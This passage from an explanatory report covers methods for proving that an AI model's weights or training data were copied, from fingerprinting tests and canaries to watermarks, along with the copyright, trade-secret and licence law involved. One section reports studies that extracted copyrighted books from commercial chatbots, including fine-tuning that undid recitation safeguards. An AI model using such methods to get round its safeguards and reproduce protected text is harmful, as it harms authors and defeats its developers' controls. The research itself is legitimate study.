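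In other cases, investigators may know who developed a suspicious model but not which model it was derived from. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with a list of candidates and compare their answers with the suspect model's. If one candidate's answers are closer than chance would explain, they move it to a list of likely ancestors. They repeat the test on the rest until no remaining candidate is that close.

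In the team's main tests, this method limited the chance of leaving a true ancestor off the final list to 5 per cent. In trials with 50 candidates and two true ancestors, the list contained both ancestors 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 models. But the method can only find ancestors that are among the candidates. If a company had used a hobbyist's little-known version of Llama, the candidates might include only Meta's original, and the method would identify that as the ancestor instead.

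### How the newer tests compare

After withdrawing its claim about Solar, Sionic AI recommended two other fingerprinting methods. One was REEF, which gives two models the same sentences and compares their internal representations, the lists of numbers they compute for each sentence. Later work suggests REEF could also have led to a false accusation.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found two problems with REEF. REEF's similarity measure gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 values. A standard correction reduced this to 0.001. Even with the correction, seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another, although REEF takes only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. One small Qwen model scored higher with a different Qwen model than with its own fine-tuned version.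 The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so much of the similarity seems to come from training on similar material.

Tang and colleagues instead record how the representations change from one layer to the next. They report that this fingerprint separates related models from unrelated ones and still works after fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the weights), quantisation and merging. It takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, so a developer could easily keep one for every release.

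*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests for copying using only the weights. The method multiplies each block's input matrix by its output matrix. Reordering the units between the two matrices doesn't change the product. Training gives these products a pattern that all models share, so the method subtracts that pattern and compares what is left.

In tests on small language models, quantised copies scored 0.999 on average, fine-tuned copies 0.980 and pruned copies 0.937. The lowest score for any derived model was 0.855, and the highest for any unrelated one was 0.004. Among public models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against Llama 2, while seven unrelated models scored below 0.001. Code Llama, which had long further training, scored only 0.336. That is still far above the unrelated models, but seven are too few for a formal error rate, because scoring higher than all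 of them supports a p-value no lower than 1/8.

| Test | Access to the suspect model | Evidence on false positives | Changes it survived | Detects distillation into new weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Weights, with the same architecture | Exact p-values | Long further training | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust test | Weights | Behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs | Fine-tuning, pruning and partial reuse | No |
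| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Queries | Exact p-values | Fine-tuning and averaging of fine-tuned versions | Not established |
| Hu and colleagues | Queries | Near zero | Further training and quantisation | Not designed to |
| Qiu and colleagues | Queries | About 0.1 extra models per list in one setting | Chains of fine-tuned models | Not established |
| Chen and colleagues, Trace | Weights | Derived pairs scored at least 0.997; no other pair exceeded 0.930 | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and merging | Not established |
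| Thakur and Khoury | Weights, with the same depth and width | No unrelated model above 0.004 in the language-model test | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and merging in a LoRA | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Weights, to run the model and read its internal values | Separated several families of models | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and merging | Not established |

The studies used different sets of models, so the table can't be used to rank the tests. Zhu's test has the best-supported error rate if both files are available, and Kuditipudi's does if the suspect model is private and the developer has kept the training order. People may try to disguise a copied model. Most of the studies try to simulate this, but they can't cover every disguise, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. All these error rates are for language models and may not apply to image models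 such as NovelAI's.

### Distilled models

Tests that compare weights generally miss distillation, since a student's weights can be unrelated to its teacher's. Zhu's team counts such a student as independent by definition. Thakur and Khoury trained three students to imitate their source models, and the students scored 0.002 on average, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models.

A model named as a distillation of another may not contain that model's weights. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1. A weight test would correctly link them to Qwen or Llama but would not reveal R1's contribution.

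Tests based on answers have a different problem. A student behaves somewhat like its teacher, but models that learned from similar data also behave alike. Kuditipudi's team found that two such models can be more alike than a source model and its real derivative. The team's test might detect distillation, since a teacher's answers depend on the teacher's training, but the main experiments didn't include distilled students. For now, unusual shared mistakes and records of who sent the queries are probably better evidence.

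### Models that share a base

Many hobbyists face a further difficulty because they fine-tune models that thousands of other people also use. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Llama 2 to answer questions about beekeeping, and a company later releases a similar model. Zhu's test might give a p-value of almost zero. But it would do the same for any two models made from Llama 2, so the result would show only that both contain Meta's weights. These tests also don't show which of two related models came first.

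The hobbyist needs to subtract Llama 2's weights from both models and compare the changes. If the models were trained separately for different tasks, the cosine similarity between the changes should be close to zero, as Ilharco and colleagues found. Cosine similarity works better here than it did for LayerNorm weights, because the changes can be positive or negative and have no large common average. If the company had started from the beekeeping model and trained it only a little more, the similarity would be close to 1.

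The same comparison could help to untangle merges. If someone averages n models whose changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between the merged model's changes and those of any one contributor is 1/√n:

| Models averaged | Each model's share | Cosine similarity with each contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.35 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 0.18 |

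A language model has billions of weights, so even a score of 0.18 would stand out if unrelated changes scored close to zero. They may score higher if both people trained on beekeeping, perhaps with the same public dataset. The published error rates don't cover this comparison, because the tests treat all models from the same base as related. The hobbyist would have to measure a new error rate, using other people's beekeeping models or several trained for the purpose.

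## Testing whether a dataset was used

Most training data leaves no recognisable copy in the finished model, so the owner of a dataset has to look for small effects on the model's behaviour. A dataset of 50,000 examples with 200 tokens each contains 10 million tokens, one millionth of a 10-trillion-token training mix. Developers also tend to train a large model on most of its text only once. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives both facts as reasons why a text may leave little imprint. It adds that texts inside and outside the training data often share so many phrases that the two are hard to tell apart.

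A model may also learn a dataset's contents from other sources. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to a page about Harry Potter than to the same page about Leo Osborne, because it would have learned from encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan sites. Some authors have cited ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence that OpenAI trained on the books, but ChatGPT could have learned what it needed for the summaries from similar sources.

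### Membership inference

Membership inference looks for signs that a model trained on a particular text or image. The simplest version measures the model's average loss on a text's tokens, which is low if the model predicts the text well. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model trained on the text. But clichés have a low loss in any model, so a variant called Min-K% averages the loss over only the least likely tokens. Both versions need the model's token probabilities.

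Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Some early results looked good. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) cites AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 for tests on large models.

Many of these successes came from differences between the texts. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) examined a comparison between Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which the Pythia models could have trained on, and newer ones. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7, but this fell to about 0.5 when both sets came from the same period. They then replaced the older articles with other older articles that the models had not trained on, and the AUC was 0.7 again, which showed that the test had been detecting the age of the articles.

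A program that only counts words can also tell the supposed training texts from the unseen ones, without using the model. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, used one to check six datasets that researchers built after the models' release, and found strong differences between the two groups in all six. Besides differences in date, *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points to slight variations in how researchers collect the two sets, and to unusual texts that remain easy to tell apart even when the sets match on average.

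A stronger test called LiRA compares the suspect model with many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights each. Under ordinary training conditions, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once. A small developer could not afford to train so many reference models and would not know how the company trained its own model.

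Even a fairly good test can mislead if few of the candidate texts were in the training data. Suppose it flags 10 per cent of training texts and 1 per cent of unseen ones. About 91 per cent of its flags are correct if half of the candidates are training texts, but only about 9 per cent are correct if one in 100 is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that LiRA's flags became much less reliable with realistic proportions of training data among the candidates and models that did not overfit their training data.

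Zhang and colleagues argue that better tests would not solve the underlying problem. To measure how often a test would give a false positive for a particular company's model, outsiders would need versions of that model trained without the disputed text, which they can't make. They can run the test on other texts instead, but the model may respond differently to those for reasons unrelated to whether it was trained on them.

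### Dataset inference

Dataset inference pools weak signals from many texts. Suppose that training shifts a text's score by only a tenth of the standard deviation across texts. With 100 texts from the dataset and 100 unseen ones, the difference between the averages would be about 0.7 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 of each, it would be about 2.2 standard errors, and a difference that large in the expected direction would occur by chance in only about one in 80 tests.

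The version by Maini and colleagues works as follows:

1. The owner gives a neutral arbiter the suspect texts, along with private texts of the same kind that the model can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts.
2. The arbiter runs many membership tests on half of each set. The experiments used 52.
3. A simple formula learns which of those tests best separate the two sets.
4. The arbiter applies the formula to the remaining halves and checks whether the average scores differ.

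The team tested this method on Pythia models, using 20 parts of The Pile. With 1,000 texts, every p-value was below 0.1, and many were far lower. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. The method produced no false positives when the team compared two sets of texts that the models had not been trained on.

The assumption that the private texts are of the same kind is hard to meet. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. When they compared two sets of posts that the model had not trained on, dataset inference wrongly reported that it had trained on one of the sets. This happened in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post had its own subject and vocabulary, so even a random split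 left small differences between the sets. A dishonest owner could create such differences deliberately.

Zhao and colleagues propose generating the unseen texts with a model trained to imitate the owner's writing. One classifier distinguishes real texts from imitations using only the words, and a second also uses the suspect model's scores. The result counts as evidence of training only if the second classifier does better. They report high detection rates and few false accusations. The method accounts for differences in style, but the suspect model could still have learned from quotations or discussions of the owner's work.

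The suspect service may also return no probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) address that case. The second paper's method can fail if the company trained on fewer than half of the samples, which is a serious limitation for an owner whose dataset was heavily filtered by the company.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of an image collection a company used. The method makes altered versions of the owner's images to stand in for unseen ones, then compares the suspect model's responses to the originals and the altered versions. On one image generator with 1.5 billion weights, the estimates were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Checking 1,000 images took 42.5 minutes on one data-centre chip,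 while an earlier method would have needed more than 1,500 hours. The main experiments left out the case where the company had used none of the images, so an owner would first need other evidence of use.

### Canaries

A canary is a unique made-up item that an owner places in a dataset before publishing it. It avoids the problem of finding comparable unseen texts, because the owner creates them at the same time. Suppose a volunteer is about to publish a collection of knitting patterns:

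1. She generates 1,000 random reference codes in the same format, such as "KV7-QX2-94M".
2. She draws one at random, puts it in the collection and keeps the other 999 secret.
3. When a suspicious model appears, she measures its loss on all 1,000 codes.
4. She ranks the codes from most to least likely.

If the model was never exposed to the published code, that code is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. More generally, Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of ranking in the top k of N codes is at most k/N, so eighth place would give a p-value of 0.008. This holds for any model and any training method, and she doesn't need to know what else the company trained on. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) describes another common measure, exposure, which reaches its maximum of log₂ N (about 10 for 1,000 codes) when the canary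 comes first.

As with tests on weights, a false match becomes more likely if she checks many models. With 50 unrelated models, her code would have about a 5 per cent chance of ranking first in at least one. She must also be able to prove that she drew the code before seeing the results. Otherwise she could test the model and then claim to have published whichever code ranked first. The code must also be meaningless, because people might repeat an interesting one elsewhere.

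A model may not memorize a canary that appears only a few times in its training data. Meeus and colleagues hid made-up passages as canaries in public-domain books, then trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens that included the books. They could not detect passages repeated 100 times. A 100-token passage repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, but the copies totaled 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the study.

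Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) got better results with a larger model in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. They could reliably detect hashes that programmers had happened to post on a question-and-answer site, if the hashes occurred at least 90 times in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. Model size probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, since larger models memorise more, though hashes are also more unusual than sentences. In smaller experiments, Wei and colleagues found that canaries became harder to detect as the training data grew, unless the model grew too. Putting the same canary in more than about 200 documents added little benefit.

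Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, can destroy the repetition that makes a canary detectable. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying each copy of a canary slightly, but warns that quality filters might remove canaries and that a determined developer could search for them. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the company didn't use the dataset.

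A positive result shows that the model learned the code, but not where the company got it or what licence came with it. If someone re-uploads the knitting patterns with the code included, a company may train on that copy without visiting the original page. A web page that quotes only the code could also produce a positive result. Finding separate canaries from several parts of the collection would make it less likely that the model learned them from such a page.

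It is also too late to add canaries to a dataset that is already public, though the dataset may happen to contain something that works like one, as with the bamboo-slip characters that exposed Llama3-V.

### Watermarked text

An owner can also spread a signal through the whole dataset by changing its wording. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses a language model to rephrase every document several times, with a different secret key steering the choice of words in each version. The owner publishes one version, keeps the others private and later checks whether the suspect model assigns a higher probability to the public version than to the private ones. Comparing versions of the same document removes most of the differences in subject that confound dataset inference.

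The team tested STAMP by continuing the pretraining of a Pythia model with a billion weights on 6.7 billion tokens. The data included four sets of test questions, each appearing once and making up less than 0.001 per cent of the total. The p-values for these sets ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0000066. STAMP produced no false positives for models that had not seen the questions, but *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) found that STAMP's false positive rate could exceed the stated level. STAMP also needs token probabilities.

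Huang and colleagues propose a method that needs only the model's answers. They choose 250 random pairs of ordinary words, such as "primarily" and "occurs", and edit the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and count how often the secret pairs occur together compared with other pairs. A model that never trained on the dataset would favour the secret pairs only by chance, so the false positive rate is known, as with a canary.

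The experiments covered four models with up to 9 billion weights and three datasets. The typical p-value was below 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the p-value was below 0.05 in 58 of 60 separate runs. The method also worked when watermarked text made up less than 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, which could help a small developer whose dataset a company uses for fine-tuning. In pretraining, the share could be thousands of times smaller, and these experiments don't show whether the watermark would still be detectable.

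*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) adds invented facts to documents, much as mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to catch copiers. The owner can later check whether a model was trained on the dataset by asking it about those facts, even after the developer has trained it to follow instructions. However, honest users of the dataset also get the false information. Rewording the text can also spoil a dataset of poems or historical letters, whose value lies in the exact words.

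### Extracting memorised passages

If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt, it is very unlikely to have done so by chance. This test doesn't require the owner to have prepared the text in advance, and a judge can understand the result without statistics. But models memorise unevenly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books, in whole or in part. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book.

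Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long, nearly exact passages from four commercial models, though most of their experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less. The Decoder reports that attempts to extract one Harry Potter book cost between $1.37 and about $120, depending on the model. The $1.37 attempt cost so little because the model soon refused to continue.

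Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that harmless-looking fine-tuning can undo the safeguards. They used only Haruki Murakami's novels to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. When given summaries of other writers' books, the models produced exact passages from books by more than 30 authors, some over 460 words long. For some books, the matching text covered 85 to 90 per cent of the words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average was about 7 per cent, and its longest match was 26 words.

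Those percentages include any run of at least five matching words, collected over 100 attempts at each passage. In the tests on other authors, about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Long runs are much better evidence. For example, runs of more than 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

Murakami's novels could not have supplied Gaiman's sentences, so the models must have learned them earlier. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels and got similar results for *The Handmaid's Tale*, but models fine-tuned on machine-written stories reproduced almost no long passages. Later training can hide much of the text a model has memorised. Before Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B to follow instructions, the model could reproduce up to 92 per cent of a book by the same measure. Afterwards the figure was between 10.5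 and 24.5 per cent, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. A chatbot's failure to recite a text is therefore weak evidence that the text was not in its training data.

The study also looked at how the books had reached the models. The team searched two collections of web text, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the longest passages it had recovered. About 90 per cent of those longer than 150 words had no exact match. When the team ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13 per cent were missing, so ordinary web pages could have supplied most of them. The team also found 80 of its 81 books in Books3 or LibGen. This is consistent with training on pirated copies, but well-known books would probably be in those collections whether or not a company had trained on them.

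Extraction is least useful to the owner of an obscure dataset. Liu and colleagues found that the models reproduced popular books much more fully than less popular ones, with a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and the share recovered. Popular books have many copies and quotations online, while a hobbyist's dataset may have only one copy. A failed extraction doesn't rule out that a dataset was used, and membership inference may still detect it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it.

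### Comparison with court-ordered disclosure

Much of the firm evidence about training data has come from company records. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can enforce the demand. Authors obtained Meta's internal messages about torrenting and Nvidia's internal documents this way. The same process allowed a judge to find that an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded Books3 knowing the copies were unauthorised. None of the tests above could have established who downloaded a file, when, or what they knew about it.

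| Method | What the owner must do before publishing | Access needed | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Nothing | Token probabilities | Very little, without a known false positive rate |
| Dataset inference | Keep back closely matching texts, or generate them later | Usually token probabilities | Probable training on the dataset, if the texts really match |
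| Canary | Insert a randomly chosen string | Token probabilities | Exposure to the string, from any copy |
| Watermarked text | Reword the dataset | Token probabilities or answers, depending on the method | Probable training on the reworded version, from any copy |
| Extraction | Nothing | Answers, and sometimes permission to fine-tune | Training on the passage, from any copy |
| Court-ordered disclosure | Nothing | The company's records | Which files the company obtained, and often how it used them |

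Disclosure also has gaps. A download record doesn't prove that a company trained on the file, and Anthropic denied doing so for its commercial language models. Companies may also dispute how far the search for evidence should go, as Nvidia has done. Testing the model could help show whether it was trained on the file, and a court could strengthen the test by ordering access to token probabilities. Maini and colleagues similarly proposed that an arbiter run the test.

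The owner also has to sue and keep the case going long enough to get the documents. The authors suing Nvidia did this without a statistical test, by citing what Nvidia had published about its models. A small developer facing a company that publishes nothing might use a canary result to make the allegation plausible.

Extraction can also matter legally because it concerns what the model gives its users. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026), an article by an American lawyer, quotes the ruling in the Meta case that Llama could not generate "enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter". In the Anthropic case, the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. Liu and colleagues argue that their results could change how courts weigh fair use in later cases. A company could reply that ordinary users don't fine-tune a model before asking it about a book. The German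 ruling on song lyrics, which is under appeal, shows that extraction can already decide a case outside the United States.

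## What the law offers the owner of copied weights

Proof that a company copied a model's weights is useful in court only if the developer had a legal right to stop the copying. The main intellectual property laws of the United States, the EU and China don't mention weights, so developers have to rely on laws written for other things, such as novels, recipes and telephone directories. The five main routes are copyright, trade secrets, licences and contracts, unfair competition, and the EU database right, but undisclosed reuse usually breaks none of these laws.

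### Copyright

Copyright would be the most useful right because it binds everyone, including a company that got the weights from a stranger's re-upload. The developer would have to prove that the company copied the weights and that copyright covers them, but no well-known ruling has decided whether it does. If the developer succeeded, a court could ban further copying and award damages. In the United States, an owner who registered the work in time can claim up to $150,000 for wilful infringement without proving any loss, which would help a hobbyist who gives models away.

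The argument against copyright in weights starts with authorship. In March 2025 a US appeals court confirmed, in Thaler v. Perlmutter, that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The applicant had named an AI system as the only author of a picture. Weights raise a similar problem because, although an engineer chooses the data and the number of layers, a training program sets the value of each weight.

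Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, an article on a legal blog, gives two more objections. The first is that weights are numbers, not text in a programming language. The second is that each weight does a technical job that only a number can do, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a feature is not original if its technical function dictates its form. The article considers this last objection the hardest to answer.

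On the other side, copyright protects compiled programs, which also consist of numbers that people can't read. A developer could also argue that choosing the data, architecture and training settings gives a person enough control over the weights to be their author, much as a photographer is the author of a picture that a camera records. But the developer can't predict any of the weights, whereas a photographer usually has a fair idea of how the picture will look.

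Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, thinks that copyright might protect a model's structure in the way it protects software, because a person designs it in code, but that the weights have a weaker claim. Its book *人工智能3.0* ("Artificial Intelligence 3.0", 2025) explains the difference with a rough comparison to the formula y = ax + b. A programmer writing ordinary software chooses a and b, whereas a developer training a model chooses only the form of the formula and supplies pairs of x and y, from which the computer works out a and b. Given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 5), for instance, it would find that a is 2 and b is 1.

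In this example, anyone with the same pairs would get the same numbers, which makes them look more like facts than an author's choices. A large model has many good solutions, so training it again from different random weights gives a different result, but that variation comes from a random number generator.

The distinction disadvantages hobbyists, who usually take the structure from a model such as Llama and contribute only new weights. People who merge models do choose the proportions themselves, but a recipe of three models and three percentages contains very little for copyright to protect. Copyright in the software supplied with a model doesn't protect the weights either, because a copier can run them with different software, as Wolters Kluwer points out.

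### What takedown notices established

Some developers have acted as if copyright covered their weights. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can ask a website to remove a file that a user uploaded. A website that complies promptly avoids liability for the user's infringement, so it has reason to remove the file without deciding who is right. The uploader can object, and the website can then restore the file unless the owner sues.

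Anlatan claimed rights in the leaked NovelAI model files in its notices, but the notices did not establish that copyright protected the weights, because no judge considered the question. The notice to GitHub also covered server code, so GitHub had a reason to act whether or not copyright protected the weights.

A takedown notice costs a small developer almost nothing and will often work, since few uploaders want a lawsuit. But it can only remove a public copy, so it doesn't help against a company that keeps the weights on its own servers.

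### Trade secrets

Trade secret law doesn't require an author, so it suits weights better. The American and European rules are similar. The developer has to prove three things:

1. The weights were secret, and were valuable partly for that reason.
2. The developer took reasonable measures to keep them secret.
3. The company acquired them by improper means, such as theft, deception or a breach of confidence, or used them when it knew or should have known that they had come from someone who did.

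Which precautions are reasonable depends on the developer's circumstances. A two-person firm doesn't need a security chief, but a judge would expect passwords, restricted access and confidentiality agreements with anyone who receives a copy. If the claim succeeds, a court can ban the company from using the weights and order it to pay the developer's losses and hand over its own gains, or to pay a reasonable royalty. An American court can add up to twice that amount if the company acted wilfully and maliciously.

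Publishing the weights ends their trade secret protection, whatever the licence terms. Beijing courts applied the same rule to a dataset in a case described in *科技法治典型案例集* ("Typical Cases on Technology and the Rule of Law"), a casebook from the city's authorities. A company had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and published 200 hours of it under an open licence. Those 200 hours could no longer be a trade secret, even though the licence set conditions on their use.

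If somebody else leaked the weights, the owner can sue the leaker, but the weights may no longer be a trade secret. In DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner (2004), a California appeals court overturned a ban on posting a DVD decryption program because the program had already spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. NovelAI's weights and Mistral's Miqu spread in much the same way. A company that later downloaded a merged model containing them might also have had no reason to suspect a leak.

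### Whether distillation is an improper means

American law expressly allows reverse engineering, which means testing a product or taking it apart to learn how it works. Distillation looks a lot like this, because the student's developer studies only answers that any customer can get, while the teacher's weights stay secret.

An owner can still argue that it was deceived, since American trade secret law lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret. If Anthropic's allegations about false accounts are right, it has a much stronger case than a company complaining about an honest customer.

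The developer could also argue that the number of answers collected made the collection improper. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), the defendants had used a program to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a website that gave them to anyone for free. A US appeals court held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because a program can collect far more quotes than a person could. But enough quotes reproduce part of the insurance database, while distillation doesn't reproduce the teacher's weights. The developer would therefore have to show that the answers revealed something secret, such as the pattern of labels in a private dataset.

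Terms of service that forbid reverse engineering help the owner more in Europe than in the United States. In Europe, people can lose the right to test a product if they have a valid duty not to. In the United States, breaking such terms may be only a breach of contract.

In the earlier example, the two people with the parish-register model would probably lose a trade secret claim, because the larger company paid for its transcriptions and used no false accounts. If the terms banned training on the transcriptions, the pair could still sue for breach of contract.

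### xAI v. OpenAI

An owner may know that someone took a secret and still be unable to connect the theft to a competitor. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached its employees to obtain confidential information. According to Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged that an engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded all of xAI's source code to a personal cloud account, and that another employee had copied code to a personal device before joining OpenAI.

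OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time.

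xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time permanently. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that asking a new employee about past work was not the same as encouraging theft.

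The case ended before xAI had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets, which Tishler thinks might have been even harder. If a competitor steals a customer list, the customers start getting calls, but a stolen training method may leave nothing in the finished model that outsiders can recognise. American courts also often expect the owner to specify the secret before seeing any of the defendant's records.

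Tishler suggests looking for circumstantial evidence. In WeRide v. Huang (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of founding a competitor with stolen code. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The judge accepted this as support for a preliminary injunction. Autodesk v. ZWCAD (2015) survived a motion to dismiss partly because the two companies' programs had the same unusual bugs.

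A developer whose actual weights are in another product is better placed than xAI was. Some tests for copied weights need only the product's answers, so they could provide evidence of use before the product's maker hands over any records. But a match doesn't show how the maker got the file, so the developer would still need evidence of improper means, or of what the maker knew about the file's origin.

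### Licences and contracts

When the developer has published the weights, the claim will usually depend on the licence. If copyright covers the weights, the licence is permission to copy them, and anyone who copies them without that permission infringes, even if they never agreed to the licence. If copyright doesn't cover them, the licence is only a contract, and the developer must prove that the company that copied the weights accepted it and broke one of its terms.

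ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), an American case about telephone listings, shows whom a contract can bind. A customer bought a disc of listings and sold access to them online, although the disc's licence banned commercial use. The appeals court enforced the licence against the buyer without finding that copyright protected the listings. It said the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street.

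Many users of hobbyists' models are in that finder's position. Suppose Ana publishes weights under a non-commercial licence, Ben re-uploads them with an Apache 2.0 tag, and a company downloads Ben's copy. Ana may be able to sue Ben if he accepted the licence when he downloaded the file. The company never agreed to Ana's terms, and Ben had no right to give it permission. But if copyright doesn't protect the weights, the company may not have needed permission. A hosting service can cause the same uncertainty, as when Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks.

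Suing for breach of contract can also bring the developer little. Courts normally award the money the developer lost because of the breach, and a developer who gives a model away and asks only for credit may find it hard to show any loss.

### Stockfish v. ChessBase

Volunteers can enforce a licence if copyright clearly covers what they made. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers develop under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may sell a modified version, but they must offer its source code under the same licence. In 2021 two of the leading developers, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, sued the German company ChessBase in Munich over its products Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6.

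Stockfish's *Statement on Fat Fritz 2* says that ChessBase changed only a few lines of Stockfish's code, including the program's name and list of authors, and added new neural network weights that it considered proprietary. Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* complains that few customers knew they were paying for a modified version of a free program. Anyone who violates the GPL loses the permission it grants, and the developers asked the court to enforce this because ChessBase had violated the license repeatedly.

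The two sides settled in November 2022. Lichess' *Settlement Reached in Stockfish v ChessBase* reports that ChessBase conceded it had violated the licence in both products. It accepted a temporary ban on distributing Stockfish. The terms quoted by Chessengeria, a chess website, also required ChessBase to appoint a compliance officer and offer the source code for download. A non-profit group would check the code, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Stockfish* (2022). The volunteers got most of what a free-software project could want without having to show lost sales.

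The case settles little about weights, because the developers relied on copyright in code that people had written, and the disputed weights were ChessBase's own. During the lawsuit, Muller, in *Stockfish*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, listed questions the court might have to answer, including whether a neural network is a computer program with the weights as its machine code, and what would count as its source code. The settlement left both open. Another forum user, IrishGambit, wrote in *SF vs ChessBase declared a draw* that ChessBase agreed to release any networks it made for Stockfish-based products under the GPL. If so, that was one company's promise, and other developers can't rely on it.

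### Douyin v. Yiruike

A Chinese court has protected weights more directly. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled that a company had competed unfairly by using the structure and parameters (another word for weights) of someone else's model. According to the Beijing casebook, this was China's first final judgment to protect a model's structure and parameters.

The owner was Douyin, ByteDance's video app and the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. In June 2020 Douyin introduced an effect that turned users' faces into manga drawings. Fifty days later Yiruike, which runs the camera app B612, introduced a similar effect.

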